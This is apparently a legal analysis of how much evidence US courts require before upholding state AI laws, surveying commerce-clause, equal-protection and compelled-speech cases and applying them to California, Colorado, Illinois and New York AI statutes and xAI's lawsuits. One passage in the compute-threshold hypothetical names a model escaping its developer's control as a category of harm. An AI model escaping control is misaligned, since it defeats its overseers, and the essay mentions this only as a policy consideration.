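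For laws that treat local and outside businesses alike, judges use the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its claimed local benefits. The plaintiffs in *Clover Leaf* also argued that the law failed this test, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The burden was slight, since most dairies already used several kinds of packaging. The Court also counted the energy and waste benefits in full, although the lower courts had found that they did not exist. A debatable benefit can therefore also satisfy *Pike*, at least when the burden is small.

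States face a harder test when they openly favor their own businesses, but even then they may act before scientists agree. Maine banned imports of live baitfish, so in *Maine v. Taylor* (1986) it had to prove that it could not protect its waters in a less discriminatory way. Its experts testified that imported fish might carry parasites and that there was no practical way to inspect them. An expert for the bait dealer challenging the ban disagreed. The Court upheld the ban and wrote that Maine did not have to wait for irreversible damage or scientific consensus.

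In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court made it harder to challenge state laws under *Pike*. California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to rebuild barns or give up a large market. No justice accepted the producers' argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

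The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four, before any trial. Justices Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh the producers' costs against moral benefits such as the humane treatment of animals. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought the producers had alleged extra costs for some companies but not a substantial burden on interstate commerce. But six of the nine justices were willing to use *Pike* balancing in a suitable case, so a company that can show a substantial burden may still persuade a judge to look at whether a law works.

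Judges went furthest in demanding evidence of efficacy in abortion cases. Texas required abortion doctors to have admitting privileges at a hospital within 30 miles, and clinics to meet the building standards of surgical centers. As the privileges rule took effect, the number of clinics fell from about 40 to about 20. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court weighed this burden against the medical benefit shown at trial. When a justice asked whether the privileges rule would have helped even one woman get better treatment, the state's lawyer could not point to such a case in the record. The Court struck down both rules.

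That decision never helped ordinary businesses, because the Court distinguished laws that burden a constitutional right from economic regulation. It no longer protects clinics either, because *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) ended the constitutional right to abortion and applied rational basis review to abortion laws, including those meant to protect patients' health. Texas could probably defend the same two rules today without evidence that they had helped anyone.

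### Duties to test, keep records or admit an auditor

Several AI mandates include duties that compel little or no speech, such as the audits in Illinois and New York City. Colorado's new law on automated decisions also requires companies to keep records for at least three years, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

If a developer challenged the Illinois audit requirement as irrational, its best evidence might be the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors paid by their clients often filed false readings. Illinois could answer that auditors of famous AI companies may be more careful, that an audit may catch a developer that skipped a promised test, or that the requirement may help a young auditing profession grow. Each answer is plausible and none has been disproved, so the judge would probably uphold the requirement without a trial. The judge would probably also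 reject the trade association's complaint that Illinois had no qualified evaluators, because legislators heard it and disagreed.

A testing duty would have to be very strange to fail in court. For example, a state would have trouble naming a purpose for a law that made developers run a test and delete the results before anyone read them. The faults found in New York City's audits do not make the audit requirement purposeless, because a legislator could reasonably think a flawed audit better than none.

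This leniency covers only part of each law. A company that dislikes New York City's rule can challenge just the duty to publish the audit summary, because courts review compelled speech more closely. If it won, employers would still have to pay for audits but would not have to show them to anyone outside the company. The audit requirement is easier to defend in court, but on its own it would do little to reduce harm. Developers may also argue that a testing rule regulates speech if it forces them to change what a model writes.

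Inspection by officials raises a separate issue under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that hotels must show police their guest registers on demand, because a hotel had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers, and the Court did not require Los Angeles to show that inspecting them reduced crime. A state that wants its own staff to inspect a developer's test records can avoid this defect by letting the developer object to a judge or hearing officer first.

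The commerce clause gives developers a somewhat better argument, though still a weak one at present. Illinois's audit requirement falls mainly on companies with headquarters elsewhere, but that alone does not make it discriminatory. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in *Clover Leaf* that it had upheld a Maryland law barring oil producers from running gas stations, even though every producer was from out of state. The argument is weaker still in California, where several leading developers are based. Justice Brennan called the presence of local businesses among those a law harms a "powerful safeguard" against abuse.

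A developer with a single national model would have a much stronger case if state laws conflicted as they did over mudguards, for example if one state required a safety filter that another prohibited. The states' deadlines for incident reports differ, but a company that always meets the shortest one satisfies them all. Rules about training also burden developers more than rules about paperwork. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer can't afford to train a separate model for each state.

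If such a case reached trial, a judge might have to weigh the law's benefits. In *Kassel*, the parties could compare the accident records of long and short trucks. A developer has no similar record that could show an audit's benefit is illusory, so the lack of evidence would probably help the state.

### Where the federal challenges stand

The Trump administration set out to challenge state AI laws under both the commerce clause and preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules, and in January 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi created an AI Litigation Task Force for this purpose. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo named three possible grounds: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts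 with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise illegal. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws for the Justice Department by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The main test was a challenge to Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law that required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and companies using the systems to carry out yearly impact assessments. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. Among other claims, it argued that the law reached development done entirely outside Colorado, where the company has no offices, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). It also made a *Pike* claim.

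After *Ross*, the argument about out-of-state effects looks weak. Colorado's law applied where a system affected Colorado residents, much as California's law applied to pork sold in California. The *Pike* claim had better prospects because xAI said it would have to redesign or retrain its Grok model to comply, a larger burden than filing a report.

The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Its complaint rested on equal protection rather than mainly on the commerce clause, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department objected that the law exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) adds that the department complained of compelled speech and undue burdens. If a judge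 treated the exemption as a racial classification, Colorado would face strict scrutiny and have to produce strong evidence for the exemption.

No judge ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an order that both xAI and Colorado had requested, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). xAI may wait to seek an injunction until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, and the attorney general cannot start enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

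The legislature then replaced the law with SB 26-189, signed on 14 May. The new law dropped the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Companies must instead tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain bad outcomes and offer human review. The lawsuit may have sped up the change but did not start it, since a working group convened by the governor had published a proposed rewrite three weeks before xAI sued. No court decided whether Colorado could impose the testing duty before the state dropped it.

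The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Jones Walker warns that the federal order may delay enforcement past that date. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, suggests that some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot, meaning a court would have nothing left to decide on them.

xAI did not use the commerce clause against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. It relied on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), and a judge refused to block the ban in September. The judge gave xAI's delay in suing as the main reason and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win in the end. xAI appealed.

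A Justice Department memo of 13 October has since merged the January group into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits over AI, but most of its stated aims concern foreign governments, criminals and fraud. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its effect as uncertain. The task force could still sue more states, but the October memo gives such lawsuits less prominence than Bondi's memo did.

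A more basic difficulty with preemption is that the administration is seeking a single national AI policy without a law like the one Congress passed for airlines, which expressly kept states out. It is relying on lawsuits and executive action instead, and creating a task force does not displace any state law, according to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy suggesting that some state AI laws could conflict with federal consumer protection standards, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Pares Back AI Law*. But a policy statement usually lacks the force of law, so a court would still have to find the conflict in a federal statute or binding regulation.

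Congress could end the argument by preempting state laws. A bipartisan House draft released in June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Such a law would probably block SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but it might not affect New York City's audit law, because that law regulates employers. Proving that the state laws work would not save them, because judges in preemption cases ask only what Congress meant to displace.

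## Regulating one part of a problem at a time

AI mandates often leave out some sources of the harm they target. SB 53 covers only companies that train very large models, New York City's audit law covers hiring and promotion but not pay, and AB 2013 exempts defense models that only the federal government can use. A covered company may ask why others do not have to comply. US judges who apply the lenient rational basis test usually answer that a legislature may deal with only part of a problem. When a law restricts or compels speech, judges may treat such omissions as a sign that the law does not do what the state claims.

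### Trucks, eyeglasses and legal fees

In the 1940s New York City banned advertising vehicles from its streets because posters distract drivers and pedestrians. A business could still put its own notices on its own delivery trucks, so a cigarette dealer could have advertised Camels on his. The Railway Express Agency, which ran about 1,900 trucks in the city, sold the space on their sides, and a court fined it for carrying posters for Camel cigarettes, a circus and a radio station.

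The company argued that this violated equal protection, the constitutional rule against arbitrary differences in treatment. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Railway Express Agency, Inc. v. New York* (1949), Justice William Douglas answered that city officials might have thought owners' notices about their own businesses caused less trouble, and that he could not say they were wrong. He said the vivid displays in Times Square might be a greater distraction but called this immaterial, because equal protection does not require a government to remove every evil of the same kind or none at all.

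Justice Robert Jackson voted with the majority but saw a danger in this reasoning. Officials who are allowed to regulate only a few people can escape the "political retribution" that would follow if they regulated many. A ban on all truck advertising, for instance, would have angered the city's large newspapers. Jackson also noted that a city that loses an equal protection case can still regulate if it covers more people. An AI developer that won such a case might therefore face a broader law, though that law would be harder to pass.

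The doctrine's usual name, "one step at a time", comes from a U.S. Supreme Court decision six years later, *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co* (1955). Oklahoma had barred opticians from putting even old lenses into new frames without a prescription, but had exempted sellers of ready-to-wear glasses. Douglas conceded that the rule might be "needless, wasteful" in many cases, but wrote that reform "may take one step at a time". For all the record showed, the ready-to-wear trade might be small in Oklahoma or raise different problems. Nobody had shown that the trade was small, but the opticians had the burden of proof.

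The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same idea to compelled disclosure in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer partly because he advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. He argued that a disclosure rule is invalid if it misses part of the problem. The Court answered in a footnote that governments may attack problems piecemeal unless a policy affects rights so fundamental that strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, applies, and that a business's right to withhold accurate information about its services is not such a right. The footnote helps states defend AI disclosure laws if judges treat those laws as the same kind of disclosure.

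Agencies may also regulate a problem in steps. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency defended its refusal to regulate carbon dioxide from new cars by arguing that growing emissions in China and India would probably cancel out any American cut. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that agencies, like legislatures, "whittle away" at massive problems and refine their approach as they learn. The Court was deciding whether Massachusetts could sue, so the remark only indirectly supports an agency whose rule a company attacks as too narrow.

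Even strict scrutiny leaves some room to regulate one part of a problem at a time. Lanell Williams-Yulee, a Florida lawyer who ran for county judge in 2009, signed a letter asking voters for contributions of $25 to $500. Florida barred judicial candidates from personally asking for money, to protect public confidence in judges. But campaign committees could ask on a candidate's behalf, and the candidate could write thank-you notes to the donors. Williams-Yulee argued that these exceptions undercut the rule.

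In *Williams-Yulee v. The Florida Bar* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, although the state let their committees ask. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a state may focus on its "most pressing concerns". A gap in a law raises a constitutional concern when the conduct left unregulated affects the state's stated interest "in a comparable way". Roberts thought a letter signed by the candidate put more pressure on a donor than a letter from a committee. He accepted this without a study, reasoning that public confidence does not lend itself to documentary proof.

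A state should not count on courts to be as lenient in an AI case. *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* argues that the Court relaxed its usual analysis to save the ban. Roberts also stressed that choosing judges is central to a state's own government, a reason that does not apply to regulating software companies.

### Why legislators stop partway

Limited capacity is one reason to cover only part of a problem. An office with five qualified staff might read ten safety frameworks carefully or a thousand badly. A small staff should start with the worst risks, so this reason depends on evidence about where the danger is concentrated. It also justifies leaving something out only when that saves qualified people's time. Under AB 2013 companies post summaries on their own websites, so covering another company adds almost no work for the state. Capacity better explains Illinois's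 decision to require audits of only the largest developers, since few people are qualified to do them.

Legislators may also want to learn from a small group before extending a rule. This reason depends on evidence more than the others do, and much of that evidence does not exist when the law passes. California's finding that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation is consistent with such a plan. To carry it out, someone has to collect facts that could show whether extending the rule is worthwhile, and legislators have to look at them. Results from the largest companies may not apply to smaller ones. A framework that helps a company with 200 safety researchers could be an empty formality at a company with 20 employees.

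A sponsor may exempt small companies from a bill to get it passed, without any evidence about risk, and a narrow law may well be better than none. Judges who apply rational basis review don't ask about this motive. It would be a poor defense under strict scrutiny, because a state cannot justify burdening one speaker on the ground that others had more political influence. Jackson's warning applies most directly to this kind of exemption.

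### Gaps that defeat a law

A gap in a law's coverage can suggest that its stated aim is a pretext. In *Williams-Yulee*, Roberts gave the example of a city that banned ritual animal sacrifice in the name of public health and animal welfare but left alone much other conduct that harmed both. The Court had struck down that ban in 1993.

A gap can also show that a law will not work, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co.* (1995). A 1935 federal law kept alcohol content off beer labels, and the government said this prevented "strength wars", in which brewers compete by making stronger beer. But brewers could state the strength in advertisements in most of the country. They could also call a strong beer "malt liquor", and winemakers had to print the figure on wines above 14% alcohol.

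Because the ban restricted commercial speech, the government had to show that the ban would reduce a real harm to a material degree. Justice Clarence Thomas concluded that the government could not show this, because other parts of the same scheme counteracted the ban. The government pointed out that there had been no strength wars for 60 years, but Thomas replied that many factors could explain this. California would get the same reply if it defended SB 53 by pointing to several years without an AI catastrophe.

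Finally, a gap can suggest that a state is favoring some speakers over others. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm, and asked the justices to accept its legislature's prediction. Justice Antonin Scalia refused because the state bears the risk of uncertainty under strict scrutiny, so ambiguous proof was not enough.

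A psychologist whose research California relied on had admitted that the games' effect, if they had any, was the same as that of Bugs Bunny cartoons. California restricted neither cartoons nor violent books, and it let a child have any of the games if one parent, aunt or uncle approved. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive" and considered that enough to defeat it.

The video game industry also had a voluntary rating system, but about 20% of those under 17 could still buy games rated for adults. Scalia wrote that a state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress. If a court ever applied strict scrutiny to a law requiring safety frameworks, a developer could argue that the leading companies already publish them and that the remaining gap is too small to matter.

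Justice Samuel Alito voted against the ban because he thought it too vague, but he objected to Scalia's confidence. He wanted judges to be cautious about new technology and slow to dismiss legislators' views of it. His opinion is useful to a state defending an AI law, though only Roberts joined it.

Judges have wide discretion to decide which gaps make a law unconstitutional. In *Underinclusivity and the First Amendment*, Calvert compares lawmakers' task to threading a needle between regulating too little and too much, and considers the doctrine still too subjective after *Williams-Yulee*.

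### A cheap model below the threshold

Suppose a large developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations, so SB 53 applies in full. A startup with $20 million in revenue trains a smaller model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, partly on text that larger models wrote. Both models outscore the average virologist on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The startup has no duties under SB 53, although its model's training computation is above the level at which the EU presumes "systemic risk". The large developer has to publish a framework and a summary of its risk assessment, and it sues.

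| The large developer's argument | What the state must answer under rational basis review | What it must answer under strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| The startup's model is equally dangerous | A legislator could think that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models | Evidence that such small models are rare, or that they pose a different problem |
| Attackers will switch to the startup's model | Some of them may not | Evidence that the law still reduces harm |
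| The state should regulate by tested ability, which would spare harmless large models | Computing power is easier to check | Proof that a rule based on ability would not do the job |
| The revenue limit has nothing to do with danger | Small companies may struggle to afford the paperwork | Proof that the limit serves safety, or at least does not undermine it |

Under rational basis review the state wins easily. The large developer would lose even if it proved that the two models were equally dangerous, just as the city could ban the Camel poster on one truck and allow the same poster on another.

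Under strict scrutiny, the state has a good answer to the argument that its rule should depend on a model's tested ability. Nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, so such a rule would require every developer, including startups, to run the tests first. That would compel more companies to act, and probably to report.

The argument about switching is harder to answer, and its strength depends on the type of harm. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, cutting emissions from American cars would help regardless of what other countries did, because every tonne adds to the total. A model that escapes its developer's control is similar, since greater care at the large developer makes an escape there less likely whatever the startup does. Misuse is different because an attacker can choose which model to use. If 100 people want help with a weapon and the large developer's model refuses them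 all, but 40 find the startup's model, the refusals stop at most 60, and if all 100 find it, they stop nobody. SB 53 covers both types of harm, and the state could defend the law's narrow scope more convincingly by concentrating on loss of control.

The threshold will also become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. More models with dangerous abilities would then fall below the threshold, and the state's claim to be dealing with the worst risks first would weaken unless the legislature changed it.

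### Everyday harms and AB 2013's exemptions

Laws on catastrophic risk also leave out harms that are already common, such as fraud and biased hiring. That omission is a fair political complaint but a weak legal one, because judges assess such gaps against the law's stated aim, and a law can help prevent mass deaths without addressing fraud.

Omissions that fall within a law's own purpose are harder to defend. SB 53 covers only three routes to catastrophe, so it probably would not cover a medical model whose dosing error killed 60 hospital patients at once. California could answer that malpractice and product liability law already deal with hospital errors. In general, the more broadly a legislature states its purpose, the more omissions a challenger can find. It is easier to write a law that matches a narrow purpose, although under strict scrutiny that purpose must still be compelling.

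AB 2013 exempts models used solely for security and integrity, models used solely to operate aircraft, and models for national security or defense available only to federal bodies. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI says California treats some ideas, such as the training data of military models, as important enough to keep secret, while forcing makers of creative-writing models to publish. If judges accept that this discriminates by viewpoint, strict scrutiny would probably apply.

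*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the argument weak, because an exemption based on a system's purpose does not obviously discriminate by content or viewpoint. The defense exemption also fits the law's aim of informing consumers, who cannot use a model available only to federal bodies. The security exemption fits less well, since a business might buy a fraud-detection model and want to know what data it was trained on. But AB 2013 treats xAI's Grok the same as competing chatbots, unlike the California law in *Brown*, which burdened one medium and spared its rivals.

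xAI's argument that consumers gain little from the disclosures is stronger, and it does not depend on the exemptions. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) adds that only competitors will use the details, and that the law would therefore fail any level of scrutiny. The choice of test will decide the company's pending appeal, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

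### The patchwork objection

Judges usually review one law at a time, but companies have to comply with all of them. By 2028 a large frontier developer will need a safety framework under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Suppose each law costs the developer $2 million a year, and the first gets it to disclose nearly everything useful it knows. Three more states could each reasonably decide that such a law is better than nothing and pass one, but together the three laws would add $6 million a year in costs and very little information.

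The Railway Express Agency made a version of this objection, since many of its trucks came in from New Jersey. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that local authorities have "great leeway" over traffic where no federal rule conflicts. Later cases on mudguards and long trucks showed that this leeway has limits even on the roads, and judges may give states less of it for software.

Defenders of state laws reply that a company can follow the strictest version everywhere, as it can with the deadlines for incident reports. They can also argue that states learn from each other's experiments. Such learning could work for hiring audits, but it works poorly for frontier models because the same few companies sell the same models in every state. If an Illinois audit makes a model safer, New Yorkers get the safer model too, so there is no unaudited group to compare.

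A state that joins later could avoid most of the duplication by accepting documents a company has already filed elsewhere and asking only for something new, such as the audit Illinois added.

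## How much evidence the First Amendment demands for compelled disclosure

Courts look more closely at a duty to publish than at a duty to test, because the First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his license plate. A company required by law to publish a summary of its training data is also making a statement it did not choose to make, though a far less personal one.

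A state still faces the First Amendment question if it keeps the reports confidential. A 2022 California law required online businesses to assess in writing how their services might harm children. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the state pointed out that the public would never see these assessments. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, replied that the First Amendment may apply even when a compelled disclosure goes only to the government.

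Judges are less sure how the First Amendment applies to routine filings. Two other federal appeals courts refused to treat such filings as compelled speech, one in a case about a tax form on cash payments and the other in a case about an investment manager's list of holdings. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about drug prices, the majority preferred to reserve the strictest review for reports that force a company to make a political or ideological statement, but left the question open. If courts adopt that view, California could defend SB 53's incident reports more easily than the safety frameworks the law requires companies to publish.

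### Two questions that decide the test

A judge who treats a duty as compelled speech then asks whether the speech is commercial. The core example is speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit also treated warnings that shops must give customers as commercial speech, because they describe the terms of an actual or possible purchase. If the speech is not commercial, strict scrutiny normally applies.

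If the compelled speech is commercial, the judge asks whether the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial. If it is both, the judge usually applies the lenient *Zauderer* test, from the case about the lawyer who left court costs out of his advertisement. Otherwise the state must satisfy the *Central Hudson* test, from a 1980 case about a ban on advertisements that promoted electricity use. The two tests require different amounts of evidence that the law works.

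### What a state must prove about commercial speech

Under *Zauderer*, a disclosure must be reasonably related to the state's interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. States rarely need data to show this. Ohio did not have to survey the public to show that people might confuse legal fees with court costs, because the Supreme Court thought the risk obvious.

The Court took the same approach in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010). A federal law required firms that help people with bankruptcy to say so in their advertisements. A Minnesota law firm objected that the government had no evidence that the firm's own advertisements misled anyone. The Court answered that Congress had seen a pattern of advertisements promising debt relief without mentioning the potential cost, and that this was enough. That evidence concerned only the problem, and the government did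 not have to show that the required statement would reduce confusion.

*Zauderer* still sets a minimum. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018), the Court considered a California rule requiring unlicensed pregnancy centers to announce that they had no medical license. The Court called the state's justification purely hypothetical because California had nothing to suggest that the centers' visitors did not already know this. It also found the burden excessive, since a center that put up a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word government notice in as many as 13 languages.

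*Central Hudson* requires more than *Zauderer*. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary, although a reasonable fit is enough and the law need not be the least restrictive one possible. Two Florida cases show how much evidence this takes. Both concerned restrictions on what professionals could say to customers, but judges apply the same test to compelled commercial speech that does not qualify for *Zauderer* review.

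In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court struck down a Florida rule that barred accountants from approaching potential business clients in person without an invitation. Florida argued that accountants who badly need clients will bend the rules for them. The state's accountancy board offered no studies or anecdotes, from Florida or anywhere else, and relied on a statement by a former chairman that the Court considered a series of bare conclusions. The Court held that a state cannot rely on "mere speculation or conjecture" and must show that the harm is real and that the law will materially reduce it. The beer-label ban later failed the same standard.

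Two years later, in *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Court upheld a rule that barred lawyers from mailing offers to accident victims and their families for 30 days after the accident. The Florida Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, had submitted a 106-page summary of a two-year study, with survey results and complaints from people who had received such letters. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that the summary contained almost nothing about how the Bar had chosen its samples. The five-justice majority did not require that information. It added that a state may rely on studies and anecdotes from other places, and that the Court had once accepted history, consensus and "simple common sense" even under strict scrutiny.

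The Bar's evidence showed mostly that the letters upset people, and the Court inferred that a 30-day wait would help. That inference takes few steps, since a family that gets no letter cannot be upset by it. A state could argue just as directly that a summary of training data informs customers. The argument that a published safety framework prevents a biological attack has many more steps, and common sense is a weaker guide to each of them. A state defending such a law under *Central Hudson* would do better to bring studies from other fields, such as the research on emissions reports, though the developer would probably cite the research on restaurant grades in reply.

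### Predictions by a legislature

The effects of a new law can only be predicted, and the Supreme Court explained how far to trust such predictions in two cases about cable television. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast channels because it expected many stations to fail if cable companies dropped them. The rule limited the companies' choice of channels regardless of what the stations broadcast, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), it found too little evidence that stations were in danger and sent the case back to the lower court.

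The parties then spent 18 months gathering evidence, and in 1997 the Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Kennedy wrote that the Court had to decide whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether Congress was right. A judge can therefore uphold a law she expects to fail, as under rational basis review, but here only if substantial evidence supports the legislature's prediction.

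The Court also considered evidence the government collected after Congress passed the law. A state might therefore strengthen a thin record with the first years of incident reports, if the lawsuit lasted long enough.

Judges do not give this latitude to every law. In the video game case, Justice Scalia refused to apply *Turner* because that case concerned a rule that did not depend on the content of speech, whereas a law that dictates what a company must write about does.

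*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) extended intermediate scrutiny to more laws, though not clearly to disclosure laws. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Six justices applied intermediate scrutiny because the state may keep such material from children and the law burdened adults only incidentally. Texas did not have to prove that age checks worked better than filters on children's devices. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a similar federal law and kept it blocked because the government had not shown that filters would be less effective.

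The Texas law also required the sites to display health warnings about pornography. That requirement compelled speech, and a lower court had blocked it. The Supreme Court did not review the warnings, so *Paxton* gives little support to a state that wants to make AI companies publish information. It would better support a rule that restricts children's access to an AI product.

### Strict scrutiny and inconclusive evidence

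Under strict scrutiny, a state needs evidence of a real problem and must show that no less restrictive measure would solve it. Proof that the law works is therefore necessary but not sufficient. *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) is the clearest example of this burden deciding a case in which the evidence was inconclusive.

Sexual programs on some cable channels leaked through imperfect scrambling into homes that had not paid for them. Congress made the channels either scramble their signals fully or broadcast only late at night. Another part of the law already let any household ask its cable company to block a channel, but fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked. The government took this as proof that blocking on request did not work, but it could also mean that few families received the leaked programs or minded them. The trial court could not tell which explanation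 was right, and Kennedy wrote for the Supreme Court that "the tie goes to free expression."

A state that had to defend compulsory safety frameworks under this test would face the same difficulty. A developer could point to the frameworks that leading companies already publish and could also propose government-run evaluations. The state would then have to prove that neither was enough.

### How the classification decides cases

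Berkeley, California, required phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Scientists disagree about whether such exposure is dangerous. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and let the ordinance stand without requiring the city to show that the notice changed how people carried their phones. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judges accepted that the dangers were disputed but found that the notice did not force shops to "take sides in a heated political controversy".

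California lost a similar case over glyphosate, a weedkiller. An agency of the World Health Organization had classified it as probably carcinogenic, which triggered a state requirement to warn of cancer. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other regulators disagreed. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the warning was controversial because the science was unresolved. The warning then failed the *Central Hudson* test, partly because the state could have posted the information on its own website. The court also rejected a version of the warning that reported the EPA's contrary view.

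The difference between the two cases is hard to state precisely. Nobody disputed that the federal guidelines behind Berkeley's notice existed, while a reader of the glyphosate warning would probably conclude that the product was unsafe. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works, though they add that this is not a formal rule.

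A politically charged subject changes the test, as in *NIFLA*. Besides the rule for unlicensed centers, California required licensed clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but" an uncontroversial topic. Under intermediate scrutiny, the Court objected that the rule did not cover most other clinics that served poor women and that California could have run its own advertising campaign.

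California's AB 587 required social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and on how much of such content they had removed. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp.*, holding that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech but that its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" were not. It rejected the idea that any fact a customer might care about is commercial, because a state could then make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations.

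California did not argue that the law could pass strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit suggested milder alternatives, such as requiring a company to disclose whether it moderates a category of content without defining the category, or to publish a sample of removed posts, but declined to say whether these would be constitutional. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, asked how they could then count as alternatives. The objection is fair, and it shows how little a challenger may need to defeat a law under strict scrutiny.

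New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act covers much the same topics, with the same revenue threshold and the same maximum fine of $15,000 a day for each violation. X sued there too, and Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on 26 August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech law*. He considered the required reports factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to helping people choose a platform. He reasoned that Burger King exercises judgment when it sells higher-calorie food than the salad chain Sweetgreen, but the calorie count is still a fact.

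Cronan dismissed the suit without a trial, so New York never had to prove that anyone would read the reports. Unlike the California judges, he is bound by Second Circuit precedent. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit had said that *Zauderer* would govern another New York law on hateful content if that law only required platforms to disclose their policies, and it asked New York's highest court what the law required. One judge dissented.

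### Risk assessments for children

The children's law is the closest precedent for AI safety reports. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a business had to consider eight factors, including whether the design might expose children to harmful content. It then had to document the risks and write a plan, with a timetable, to reduce them. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements made companies give opinions on harm and act as censors for the state.

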